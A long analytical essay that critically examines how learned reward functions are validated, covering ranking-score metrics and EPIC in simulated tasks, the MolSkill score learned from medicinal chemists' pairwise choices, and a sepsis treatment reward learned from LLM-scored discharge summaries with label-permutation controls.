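Only the racing result shows a statistically significant advantage over Bradley–Terry. In the first three tasks, both kinds of learned reward fell well short of the reward the designers wrote.

The ratings for the two robots came from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, in which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train a reward function to order cases by people's ratings. They prove that their method's solutions are exactly the reward functions that order every rated case correctly. Muslimani and colleagues prove the equivalent for Soft-TAC as α grows without limit. Both papers call this property "complete" and "minimal", and it is a merit because neither method rules out a candidate without evidence. It also means that even perfect training on perfect rankings leaves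 every reward function that fits them as a candidate.

### What training on the score costs

If a reward function was trained to maximise this score, a result of 0.84 shows mostly that the training worked and is weaker evidence that the function matches someone's judgement. The program in the 2026 study also used the score to decide when to stop and which weights to keep, and the paper describes no preference pairs set aside for testing.

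In the lander task, higher agreement with the preferences came with fewer successful landings. The simulator's own reward function agrees with about 120 of the 148 preferences, and an agent optimizing it lands every time. The ten functions trained with Soft-TAC agree with about 134 to 139, but agents optimizing them land only 70% of the time on average. One possible reason is that many of the clips showed failures. When a crash was inevitable, the researcher preferred a quick one, which saves fuel, to one after a long hover. Ranking two crashes correctly raises a reward function's score as much as ranking a landing above a crash, although only the second ranking matters when the craft can land.

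In the racing game, the score barely predicted behaviour. The reward functions behind the lap times of 270.7 and 277.7 seconds scored 0.97 and 0.965. In another experiment, experts ranked races from aggressive to timid, and the program learned weights for overtaking and collisions while the rest of the reward stayed fixed. The timid version scored about −0.27, meaning it ordered more than 60% of its training pairs differently from the experts. Yet the agents drove timidly, with 1.0 collisions per race compared with 4.4 under the designers' reward. The fixed parts of the reward, such as the one for progress along the track, may have favoured the aggressive races regardless of the two learned weights.

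Muslimani and colleagues also ran checks that don't depend on the score. They counted landings and collisions, measured lap times, and used the fast-driving reward from one track to train agents on another, where it again gave the best laps. Such checks are possible in a simulator because a bad policy there harms no one. In a hospital, where nobody can try out a policy, the ranking may be the main check available, and a reward trained on that ranking can't be independently tested against it. Setting aside some pairs would preserve part of the check, as long as none of their trajectories also appeared in training.

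### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

An older approach compares reward functions directly, without rankings or policies. Gleave and colleagues proposed the best-known version, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential shaping:

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄

M(s) is the average reward for steps that begin in state s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

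For the two-state patient, with both states weighted equally, M is 1 for "stable" and 0 for "low pressure" under R, and 3.25 and −2.75 under R'. Both functions convert to the same standard form, which gives 0.45 for every step that ends in "stable" and −0.45 for every step that ends in "low pressure", so the distance between them is 0. An intensivist who rejected R' would not object to the standard form, so converting a learned reward before showing it to a specialist could prevent some false alarms.

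However, using EPIC to check a learned reward against expert knowledge requires a second reward function that is known to be right, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Doctors can say which of two patients did better, but few could state how many points to subtract for an hour of low blood pressure, which is why the reward has to be learned. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data, though the stand-in would then need validating too. They also suggest comparing the results of several learning methods and trusting the largest cluster, but methods that share data and components can also share artefacts, as in the ventilator study.

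EPIC also has technical weaknesses. The averages in M include steps that never occur, such as a patient going from severe shock to perfect health within an hour, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is inaccurate on steps unlike those in its training data. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning roughly that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) turned EPIC, too, from a check into a training objective, and its authors believed they were the first to do so.

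### Which cases to rank

A ranking score depends on which cases are ranked. Suppose a doctor ranks 12 sepsis stays from best to worst, with the six survivors above the six patients who died. A reward function that gives only 100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting, orders all 36 pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor as the doctor does and ties the other 30. It scores 36 / √(66 × 36) = 0.74, even though it uses no information about treatment beyond the final outcome. If all 12 patients had survived, it would tie every pair and its score would be undefined.

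Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, so that the ranking covers more than one part of the task. In Hungry-Thirsty, they drew equal numbers of trajectories from poor, middling and good agents. This variety makes gross errors easy to find, but it also makes a high score easy to get, because most pairs contrast a good case with a bad one. Pairs of similar cases are harder to rank and closer to the decisions doctors find difficult.

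The number of cases also affects how reliable a score is. For 54 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, which implies that the small sample puts about one in twelve pairs of reward functions in the wrong order. A function that ordered 12 cases at random would score between −0.43 and 0.43 about 95% of the time. The 2026 study reports that in the racing game the average score hardly changed when it used 25 to 100 of the 118 preferences. This doesn't show that 25 are enough, because the average over many random samples will be close to the full result whatever the sample size. The score from a single sample of 25 independent pairs with 80% agreement has a standard error of 0.16.

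Neither user study shows that doctors could supply a usable ranking. One ranking came from a measure of hunger and the other from a member of the research team, and the participants were engineers who used these rankings. An intensive care doctor would have to compare stays that last for days, using charts that omit what colleagues saw at the bedside. Shorter extracts would save time but may not show enough. In the racing game, extracts of under 500 steps gave scores that matched the full races less well. The doctor would also know which patients had died, and might rank their care lower for that reason alone.

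Researchers could address some of these problems by pairing patients who arrived in a similar condition, hiding the outcomes, and asking experts which patient received better care. Survival and initial severity could then explain little of the agreement, and the similar starting states would nearly meet the condition under which potential shaping leaves the score unchanged. Such pairs would be slow to find and hard to judge, and scores would probably be lower than on an easy mix of good and bad cases. Medicinal chemists, the next group of experts, had an easier task because they can compare two molecules at a glance.

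## Medicinal chemists: a score learned from their choices between molecules

Medicinal chemists design molecules that might become drugs. A computer search can propose tens of thousands of candidates, and chemists decide which to make and test, partly by an intuition they find hard to put into words. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to turn that intuition into a score that a program can compute for any molecule. They trained it on more than 5,000 choices between molecules by 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis and released it as software called MolSkill. The score correlated only weakly with existing measures of molecular quality. They concluded that it captures something those measures miss, but a very noisy score would also correlate weakly with them.

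### Five thousand choices

The chemists worked at several Novartis sites, differed in seniority, and had backgrounds in medicinal, organic, analytical or computational chemistry. Choung and colleagues showed them two molecules on a web page and asked which they would prefer to follow up after an early round of computational screening. The researchers kept the question vague because they wanted a quick gut reaction. One chemist might choose the molecule that looked easier to make and another the one that looked more like a drug, and the program would record their disagreement but not the reasons for it.

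The molecules came from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds from the medicinal chemistry literature. In two preliminary rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, all the chemists in a round judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats shown in a new order and screen position. After the first round, chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules contained a known toxic group. From then on, the team used Novartis's own filters to remove molecules with problematic groups, which left 1.83 million molecules.

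In the main study, no two chemists saw the same pair. The team sorted the pool into 1,000 clusters of similar molecules and paired molecules from different clusters. After every 1,000 answers, they ran the current model 100 times on many new pairs, randomly switching off a fifth of its units each time. They then showed chemists the pairs whose predictions varied most.

The model is a neural network that takes a molecule's substructures and computed properties and produces one score, where lower is better. The team fitted it to the chemists' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The network can score molecules that no chemist has seen.

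### How often chemists agree

In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) investigated how chemists simplify selecting compounds and whether they agree on the criteria. Choung and colleagues report that in earlier studies of this kind, where chemists mostly filtered long lists, chemists agreed only weakly with each other and with their own repeated selections. Choung and colleagues expected chemists to be more consistent when choosing between two molecules.

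Chance agreement on such pairs is about 50%, so kappa converts into the share of pairs on which two answers match. The last column of the table gives the highest accuracy a model could reach, as the next part explains.

| Two answers to the same pair | Kappa | Same choice | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one chemist | 0.60 and 0.59 | about 80% | 80–89% |
| From two chemists, first round | 0.40 | 70% | 70–82% |
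| From two chemists, second round | 0.32 | 66% | 66–78% |

Choung and colleagues also report how often each chemist made the same choice when a pair was repeated, with an average of 90%. These percentages are too high to match the kappas reported with them unless each reversed choice was counted as half a disagreement. Counting reversals in full lowers the average to 80%. Even that may overstate the chemists' consistency, since the repeats came in the same round and they could have remembered some of them. One chemist answered every repeat the same way in both rounds, while another's kappa fell from 0.49 to 0.16. With 20 repeats, a kappa of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.18, so many of the differences between individuals could be due to chance.

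Chemists agreed with each other less in the second round, although the team had removed the pairs that chemists found hardest. The filters may have removed easy pairs as well, in which only one molecule had an obvious fault. The second round also included more chemists.

Chemists had to pick one molecule even if they liked or disliked both equally, which adds noise. In *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (2024), nine chemists compared proposed synthesis steps, and answers of "both good" or "both bad" counted as half a win for each side. The study also included proposals from a deliberately poor program, so researchers could check whether the chemists were attentive enough to reject them. How researchers count "both" answers greatly affects measured agreement. In *Automating Chemical Reasoning in High‐Throughput Phase Identification With a Probabilistic,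 LLM‐Guided Framework*, four chemists judged analyses of diffraction data, and pairs of them agreed in 35–70% of cases when "both" was a separate answer and in 65–85% when it counted as agreeing with either option.

### The limit on accuracy

If a share q of chemists prefers the first molecule in a pair, two randomly chosen chemists agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If every pair divides chemists in the same proportion, 70% agreement implies an 82–18 split. A model that always picks the majority's choice will then predict 82% of individual answers, and no single score for all chemists can do better. If instead chemists are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 70% agreement means they are unanimous on 40% of pairs and split on 60%. The best model then predicts all the answers on the unanimous pairs and half of those on the others, or 70% in total. For other patterns of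 disagreement, the highest possible accuracy is between 70% and 82%.

A model can match the majority of chemists on every pair and still represent a set of preferences that no single chemist holds. If five chemists judge five pairs, and each is the lone dissenter on a different pair, the model matches each chemist on four pairs (80%), while any two chemists agree with each other on only three (60%).

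Choung and colleagues measured the model's predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives "left" a higher probability for a random pair in which the chemist chose the left molecule than for a random pair in which the chemist chose the right, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out parts of the main data, AUROC rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 answers to more than 0.74 with 5,000 and was still rising. On the preliminary rounds, which the team never used for training, it levelled off near 0.75 after three batches.

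If the team scored the preliminary rounds against each chemist's separate answers, the agreement figures imply a maximum AUROC between roughly 0.77 and 0.87, depending on how disagreement was spread over the pairs. The model would then be fairly close to the limit for a shared score. Choung and colleagues suggest the curve levelled off because these rounds contained few pairs, but a small test set would make a curve noisy rather than flat. The limit for the main data is unknown because nobody judged the same pair twice.

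High accuracy may also come from how researchers collect choices. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports 95.75% accuracy on synthetic and human data for a model that predicts choices from four listed properties. The human data were pairs taken from experts' rankings. Pairs from the same ranking are always consistent, so if the training data place A above B and B above C, the held-out comparison of A with C can be inferred from them.

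### Weak correlations with known measures

Choung and colleagues compared the learned score with properties that chemists routinely compute, including QED and the synthetic accessibility (SA) score. QED measures drug-likeness by combining features such as molecular weight and how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The SA score uses how common a molecule's fragments are to estimate how hard it is to make. QED correlated most strongly with the learned score, but no property's correlation exceeded about 0.4. The correlation with the SA score was small and suggested a slight preference for molecules that are easier to make. They concluded that the learned score was "orthogonal" to what existing software could compute.

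A property with a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the score, but five such properties, if uncorrelated with each other, would together account for 80%. A list of weak correlations therefore doesn't show that known properties explain little of the score, and the network received many of these properties as inputs. Regressing the score on all of them together would be a better test, especially if the regression allowed for curved relationships and interactions between properties. The team had also restricted the pool to molecules with a QED between 0.2 and 0.9, and narrowing the range of a measure usually weakens its correlations.

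Later work indicates that selecting only the top-scoring molecules on MolSkill also selects for QED, even though the two are weakly correlated. *E-GuARD* (Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues, 2025) used MolSkill as a stand-in for chemists while training a program to recognise compounds that interfere with laboratory tests. In each of five cycles, a generator proposed 25,000 molecules and the program added 250 to its training data. On one of four datasets, the average QED of the interfering compounds rose from 0.48 to 0.76 when the MolSkill score helped to choose them, but did not rise under the selection rules that left MolSkill out. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.4, since taking the top 1% on a score raises a property with that correlation by about one standard deviation.

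### Tacit knowledge or noise

The part of the score that known measures do not explain could be tacit knowledge, such as a chemist's ability to recognise an awkward combination of features that no formula describes. *The Chemical Imitation Game* argues that such intuition draws on causal reasoning, for instance about how the body will break a molecule down or whether a company can make it affordably. Choung and colleagues asked for quick answers, which left little time for such reasoning, although experienced chemists may have absorbed its results.

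The score's low correlation with known measures could also be due to noise. Chemists contradicted themselves on about a fifth of repeated questions, and a network trained on 5,000 such answers will have learned some chance patterns in the sample. A random score would be even more "orthogonal" to the known measures, because it would be uncorrelated with all of them.

The score predicts held-out choices with an AUROC of 0.74, which is the best evidence that it is not just noise. A model trained on shuffled choices should have an AUROC near 0.5. The paper's main text does not report training such a model, but testing on held-out choices serves much the same purpose because a model cannot predict random answers it has not seen. However, the known properties might supply all of the score's predictive power, and the part they do not explain might still be noise. Researchers could check by first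 predicting the held-out choices from QED and the other properties alone, and then adding the learned score. If accuracy improved, the score would contain information about chemists' preferences that those properties miss.

The fragment analysis is less directly relevant to the question. Choung and colleagues cut the training molecules into fragments, kept those that occurred at least five times, and gave each the average score of the molecules that contained it. Pyrimidines, imidazoles and sulfones, which are common in drugs, scored high, while thioureas, long carbon chains and sugar-like structures scored low. Noise would be unlikely to produce such a sensible list. But medicinal chemists already know these preferences and can state them, so the list is not evidence of tacit knowledge.

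In a third test, the team checked whether the score could distinguish drug-like molecules from controls that a computer had built by combining atoms. The score did so clearly and QED did not, but the controls were also much smaller. When the team compared molecules of similar size, QED could distinguish small ChEMBL molecules from the controls. Both measures were close to chance for approved drugs with about 17 non-hydrogen atoms. The learned score did better on molecules with more than 30 such atoms. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from molecular size.

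Choung and colleagues also used the score to steer a program that generates molecules. Searching for good scores produced structures that they found reasonable, while searching for bad scores produced long flexible chains and reactive groups. They had to stop the search when scores approached the limits seen in the data, about ±9, because molecules beyond those limits were odd or invalid. So the score is unreliable outside the range of its training data, and a generator will find molecules that it scores wrongly.

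The researchers judged these molecules themselves and knew which way the program had searched. The generator had also learned from existing molecules, so the score may not fully explain why its molecules looked reasonable. Chemists could judge them blind alongside a baseline set that the same generator produced with a randomised score. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes a similar blinded test of different programs. Four chemists tried to tell an AI system's proposals from similar real compounds and did no better than chance. They also showed no preference for either source when choosing candidates. Each chemist answered only 12 identification questions. The margin of error across all 48 answers is about 14 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The result still suggests that a molecule's reasonable appearance is weak evidence about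 the score used to generate it.

Another approach is to estimate the noise during training. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) learns a reward from choices between materials and also infers how often the recorded choice is reversed. With experts' choices, the guided generator beat the unguided one in 64.9% of comparisons (95% interval 58.6–70.8%). With choices based on a computed property, it did so in 74.6%. The two tasks differ, so noisier expert choices may not explain the gap.

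### Independent tests and reuse

In *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (Practical Cheminformatics, 2023), Pat Walters applied the MolSkill score to four sets of about 2,000 molecules: marketed drugs, random ChEMBL molecules, molecules with undesirable groups, and "odd" molecules with ring systems absent from ChEMBL. The first two sets scored better than the others on MolSkill, but also on QED, and the SA score distinguished the odd molecules especially well. Walters wrote that he would probably not choose MolSkill over QED, which he understands better.

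The MolSkill team replied that users must first run the Novartis filters, because the model was never trained on molecules that fail them. The team reported that after filtering, QED no longer separated the odd molecules from the ChEMBL ones, while MolSkill did. This is some evidence that the MolSkill score adds information, but only among molecules that already pass a set of explicit rules. Walters had left the filters out because he wanted to use the score as he would on a real project.

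In his test, random ChEMBL molecules also had a better median score than marketed drugs. He attributed this to the training data, which came from ChEMBL. The MolSkill team pointed out that the drug set included natural products, sugars and steroids, which are unusual in small-molecule projects. Under either explanation, the score measures how closely a molecule resembles what these chemists like in early screening, rather than its chance of becoming a drug.

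Palmacci and colleagues describe MolSkill as emulating chemists' decisions during lead optimisation, a later stage in which chemists refine promising compounds using test results. But the Novartis chemists had answered a question about early screening and saw no test results. MolSkill also didn't clearly improve the interference predictor. On the dataset where QED rose most, the main accuracy measure, a correlation between predicted and true labels, rose from 0.09 to 0.15 whether or not the selection rule included MolSkill. The rise in QED isn't evidence of added knowledge, since selecting on QED itself would have raised it more directly.

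Other researchers used the chemists' answers to test language models. In the ChemSense project, part of *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024), models correctly predicted 49–61% of 900 choices, and GPT-4o was the most accurate. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested models including OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) on 1,000 of the pairs and found that they often did no better than guessing. The same models did well on many other chemistry questions.

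Mirza and colleagues saw this as a failure to align with chemists' preferences. Some of the failure is real, since MolSkill learned to predict such choices from the molecules' structures. But each answer came from one chemist, so no model could realistically have scored 100%, and a perfect model of the majority might have scored below 80%. An earlier version of MolSkill had also made uncertain predictions for most of the pairs, so they may be harder than average.

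Asking chemists a narrower question or fitting a separate model to each chemist would remove some of the disagreement. *FSscore* (2023) rates only how easy a molecule is to make, and a chemist can adjust the score with their own choices. Separate models also let researchers compare chemists against an outside standard. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, three chemists gave feedback on molecules meant to act on DRD2, a dopamine receptor. Another model, used in place of laboratory tests, rated the resulting molecules at 0.55, 0.49 and 0.74, compared with 0.50 without feedback. Only the third chemist's feedback led to a significant improvement. A score fitted to all three chemists' answers would have mixed the useful feedback with feedback that made little difference.

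## Sepsis: a reward learned from discharge summaries and tested with shuffled labels

Choung and colleagues needed 35 chemists to answer more than 5,000 questions, but hospitals already have discharge summaries that describe how most stays went. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Sequential Treatment Decision-Making*, Tan, See and Feng (2026) used a language model to score these summaries for patients with sepsis and learned a reward function from the scores. As a negative control, they shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward function. The retrained function's correlations with patient outcomes almost disappeared.

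The control shows that the scores contain information about outcomes. Much of that information may just be whether the patient died, because only patients who died can get the two lowest scores.

### From a discharge summary to a reward

The records cover 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. About 15% of the patients died. The data for each stay run from at most 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps. Each step has 48 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

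Tan and colleagues built the reward in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-OSS-120B reads the narrative parts of the summary, along with the patient's initial SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status. It gives the stay a score from 1 to 5.
2. A program pairs stays with different scores and treats the one with the higher score as preferred.
3. A neural network calculates a reward for each step from the measurements and the treatment. Training adjusts the network so that the preferred stay in each pair tends to have the higher total.
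4. The program trims extreme rewards and compresses the rest to between −1 and 1.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died abruptly or early, perhaps avoidably |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting harm, or close to the end of life |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The language model also rates, from 0 to 1, how much each summary reveals about the treatment of sepsis. Training uses this rating in a modified Bradley–Terry formula, and minimises the average over pairs of

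w × log(1 + exp(m − (R₁ − R₂)))

R₁ is the total reward of the preferred stay, and R₂ is the total reward of the other. The weight w is the gap between the two scores multiplied by both relevance ratings, and m is a margin that grows with the gap. If two summaries have relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the pair has a weight of 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 when the scores are 5 and 2, but 0.72 when they are 5 and 4. Pairs that contrast a good recovery with a death therefore get the most weight.

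The scores describe the whole hospital stay, but the network receives data from at most three days of it. In an example from the paper, a patient with low blood pressure briefly needed a vasopressor, then received two coronary stents and went home. The language model gave the stay a score of 4 and a relevance of 0.82, and credited both the stents and the quick end to the vasopressor. The network has no input for stents, so training can link the good result only to the patient's measurements, fluids and vasopressors.

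### Clinicians checked the scores, not the reward

Three clinicians, whom the paper lists among its contributors, scored 150 summaries themselves.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between clinicians | 0.917 | 73.6% | 99.8% |
| Between the language model and clinicians | 0.910 | 72.2% | 98.9% |

The language model agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The kappas are high partly because this version of kappa penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, and a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. In a sample spread evenly over the five scores, two raters who agreed only on who had died, and otherwise scored at random, would have a weighted kappa of 0.75. But they would give the same score only 40% of the time. The rate in the study was 72%, so the language model and the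 clinicians also agreed on much of the finer grading. Agreement on relevance was lower, with a kappa of 0.661 between the language model and clinicians and 0.684 between clinicians.

All of this evidence concerns the labels. The paper reports no test in which clinicians inspected the learned reward or ranked patients for comparison with their reward totals. The scores also agree less closely with the learned reward than with the clinicians. Among test patients, the Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) between score and learned reward was 0.63.

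Some of that 0.63 correlation comes from separating patients who died from those who survived. A reward that ranked every patient who died below every survivor, but otherwise ordered patients at random, would have a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how the survivors' scores were spread. The learned reward did better, so it probably also ranks survivors in roughly the right order.

### Correlations with outcomes

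Tan and colleagues compared the learned reward with three hand-written ones. The first gives a positive reward for survival at the end of the record and a negative one for death. The second, SOFA–lactate, penalises organ failure and rising lactate, and adds a final reward for survival. The third penalises a high NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs, and subtracts 1 for a death. The table shows how the total reward for each stay correlated with that stay's outcomes.

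| Reward | Death | Discharge score | Days free of organ support | Vasopressor given | Fluid given | Time to end of shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Learned, without relevance ratings | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.41 | 0.38 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| SOFA–lactate | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
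| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

The learned reward had the strongest correlation with every outcome except death, where two rewards that include survival did better.

They then trained a version on measurements also found in AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch intensive-care database, and applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients there. The correlations were stronger than in the American data: 0.74 with days free of organ support, −0.36 with time to the end of shock and −0.69 with death. The learned reward again correlated more strongly than the alternatives with every outcome except death. The pattern therefore does not depend on one hospital's records or on how its staff write summaries. But in Amsterdam, too, very ill patients are more likely to die, so the test cannot show whether the reward measures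 good treatment or how ill the patient is.

The correlation of −0.57 with death is closer to perfect than it looks. If 15% of patients die, a reward that ranks every survivor above every patient who died has a correlation of only about −0.62, because survivors all tie on the outcome. By the same arithmetic, −0.57 means that in about 96% of pairs of a survivor and a patient who died, the survivor has the higher reward. In Amsterdam, where 22% died, the figure is about 98%. (Both figures assume that few patients have tied rewards and that test patients died at the same rate as the full group.)

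That is surprisingly accurate for a network that receives at most three days of measurements and no outcome. Standard severity scores usually do much worse at predicting hospital deaths. Tan and colleagues do not discuss this, but the reward totals should be checked for traces of the outcome. For example, records that stop at death have fewer steps to add up.

### Outcomes that are already in the labels

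Tan and colleagues say they avoid circularity by evaluating policies on outcomes independent of the training objective. But these outcomes are not independent of the scores, and they also use most of them to check the reward.

Death is the clearest case, because scores of 1 and 2 mean that the patient died, so a network that learns to reproduce the scores must give lower totals to patients who die. An early death also lowers the number of days free of organ support, which counts only days when the patient is alive. The discharge score runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home, and the language model's input included where the patient went. Its instructions describe going home as a sign of good recovery and a move to a hospice as strong evidence for a 3.

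The amounts of fluid and vasopressor are inputs to the reward network, so a correlation with them may only show how the network uses its inputs. Time to the end of shock is probably the outcome least dependent on the scores, though it too depends partly on vasopressor use. Its correlation with the learned reward was −0.22, much weaker than −0.57, but it is the most independent evidence in the table.

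Hindsight may also bias the summaries. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2026), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, note that hospitals finalise discharge summaries only after the patient's stay ends. A doctor who knows that a patient died may describe the same early treatment less favourably than if the patient had gone home. The clinicians who checked the scores read the same summaries, so their agreement would not reveal this bias.

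### What the shuffled scores rule out

For the negative control, Tan and colleagues randomly reassigned the existing scores among patients, a procedure called label permutation, and repeated the training. The number of patients with each score, the measurements, the treatments and the network stayed the same, but the scores no longer had any connection with the patients who received them. If the new reward had still correlated strongly with outcomes, the method itself would have been producing the correlations.

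With shuffled scores, the largest correlation was 0.12 in size, with vasopressor use, and the correlation with death went from −0.57 to 0.03. Most of the original correlations therefore came from the real scores. Neither the form of the network nor the way the program adds up and compresses rewards appears to be enough to produce them.

The paper does not state how many shuffles the team ran, but it gives one row of results without a range, which suggests a single shuffle. The Amsterdam test has its own shuffled row, with no correlation above 0.06 in absolute value. That test used fewer measurements, so it probably required a separate training run.

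The number matters because a network trained on shuffled scores produces some arbitrary function of the patient's measurements rather than pure noise. Such a function can easily correlate with outcomes, since sick patients differ from healthier ones on many measurements. Even if the team used only the 5,000 or so test patients, a correlation of 0.12 is more than eight standard errors from zero. Another shuffle would give a different function, perhaps with a correlation of 0.3. Rank correlations also don't depend on the size of the rewards, so a reward that barely varies can still have a high correlation.

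Repeating the shuffle would show how widely these accidental correlations vary. If N shuffles produce b correlations at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.5 with one shuffle and 0.01 with 99. More shuffles would probably confirm the result, because the gap between −0.57 and 0.03 is wide, but how probable that is can't be calculated from the published figures.

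### A reward that measures only illness would pass

Shuffling breaks every link between the scores and the patients. A reward learned from the real scores will therefore do better than one learned from shuffled scores if the real scores contain any information about outcomes, even information unrelated to the quality of treatment.

Suppose 75% of patients are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 25% are severely ill and 45% of them die. Overall mortality is 15%, as in the American data. A reward of 1 for every mildly ill patient and −1 for every severely ill one would have a correlation of −0.49 with death. It would also lose that correlation if a program learned it from shuffled scores. But this reward ignores treatment, so it would give a system no basis for choosing one dose over another, except through the dose's effect on how ill the patient is later.

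This is confounding by severity. The severity of a patient's illness affects both the reward and the outcome, so the two correlate even if the reward contains nothing about good care. Several controls would separate the effect of severity from that of treatment.

- **Shuffling within groups.** Researchers could shuffle scores among the patients who died and, separately, among the survivors. Each patient's survival would still match the score, but the finer grades would be random. If the new reward correlated with outcomes as strongly as the original, the finer grades would have added nothing. A stricter version would shuffle only among patients who also had similar initial SOFA scores and went to the same kind of place on discharge.
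- **Comparing patients of similar severity.** The correlation between reward and outcome would be calculated separately for each level of initial SOFA score. In the invented example it would be zero in both groups. SOFA is a coarse measure, so some differences in severity would remain within each level.
- **Removing treatment from the inputs.** If a network without the fluid and vasopressor doses had the same correlations, those correlations would be no evidence that the reward says anything direct about treatment.
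- **Using a mortality model as a baseline.** A model trained only to predict death from the same 48 measurements would show how much of the result needs discharge summaries at all.

Severity is harder to control for later in the stay. A patient's condition on the second day depends partly on treatment on the first, so controlling for all differences in severity would also remove some real effects of treatment. Adjusting only for the patient's condition on arrival avoids this problem but leaves later differences unexplained.

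### Do the treatment surfaces answer the objection?

Tan and colleagues also examined how the reward changes with dose. They kept patients' measurements fixed, fed the network each of the 25 treatments, and plotted the predicted reward for three levels of severity. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, more fluid and more vasopressor lowered the reward. For those with scores above 15, the reward was higher for moderate treatment than for minimal treatment.

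A reward that depended only on illness would give a flat surface, so the plots show that this one also depends on treatment, and in a different way for mild and severe illness. They don't show that it has learned which treatments help, because the same patterns could appear even if the dose had no effect on anyone. Among patients with low SOFA scores, doctors may give high doses mainly to those about to deteriorate for reasons that SOFA doesn't capture. Those patients do worse, so the network learns to penalise high doses. Among the sickest patients, minimal treatment may mean that doctors have stopped trying to prolong life. Most of these patients die, so the network learns to penalise low doses.

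Surfaces from a reward trained on survival alone would be a useful comparison. If they had the same shape, the apparent judgement about doses would not come from the summaries. Intensivists could also draw the surfaces they expect before seeing the results, since the researchers themselves judged the learned surfaces clinically plausible.

### A random policy that should have shown nothing

The correlations in the table are not adjusted for severity, but a later analysis is. Tan and colleagues trained a policy on each reward and measured how far doctors' doses were from the policy's recommendations for each patient. They related this distance to outcomes, adjusting for age, initial SOFA score, other illnesses, lactate, ventilation and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure).

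Each standard deviation of extra distance from the learned reward's policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support and 7.8 more hours of shock. For the survival-only policy, the figures were 0.62 fewer days and 5.1 more hours. The association between distance and death was similar for both policies.

The team included a policy that picks treatments at random, to check that the associations did not come from variation in doses alone. Distance from this policy should have shown no association with outcomes, but each additional standard deviation was associated with 0.21 *more* days free of organ support and 4.2 *fewer* hours of shock, both highly significant. The paper calls these associations weak or inconsistent, but 4.2 hours is more than half the learned policy's 7.8.

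The doses doctors chose can explain the result. If a drug has five dose levels, including zero, a random recommendation differs by 2 levels on average from the dose of a patient who receives none, and by 1.2 levels from the dose of a patient on the middle level. Patients whose doses are far from the random policy's are therefore often those who needed no drug, and they recover sooner. The adjustment for severity evidently did not remove this difference.

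The same problem could inflate the results of the learned policy, which favours minimal treatment for less severe patients. When doctors depart from such a policy, they usually give more treatment than it recommends, and they give more to patients who are doing badly. A policy that never treats would be a better control than a random one, because a doctor's distance from it is just the dose given. A never-treat policy also looked good in the mortality curves of Gottesman and colleagues.

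### medR: keeping death out of the reward

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) reduce the circularity by leaving mortality out of the reward formula and using it as a test. They argue that rewarding survival teaches the wrong lessons, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. They add that training signals should use only what doctors could have known at the time.

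Their method, medR, has a language model write the reward function as computer code, in the form

R = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) − C(a)

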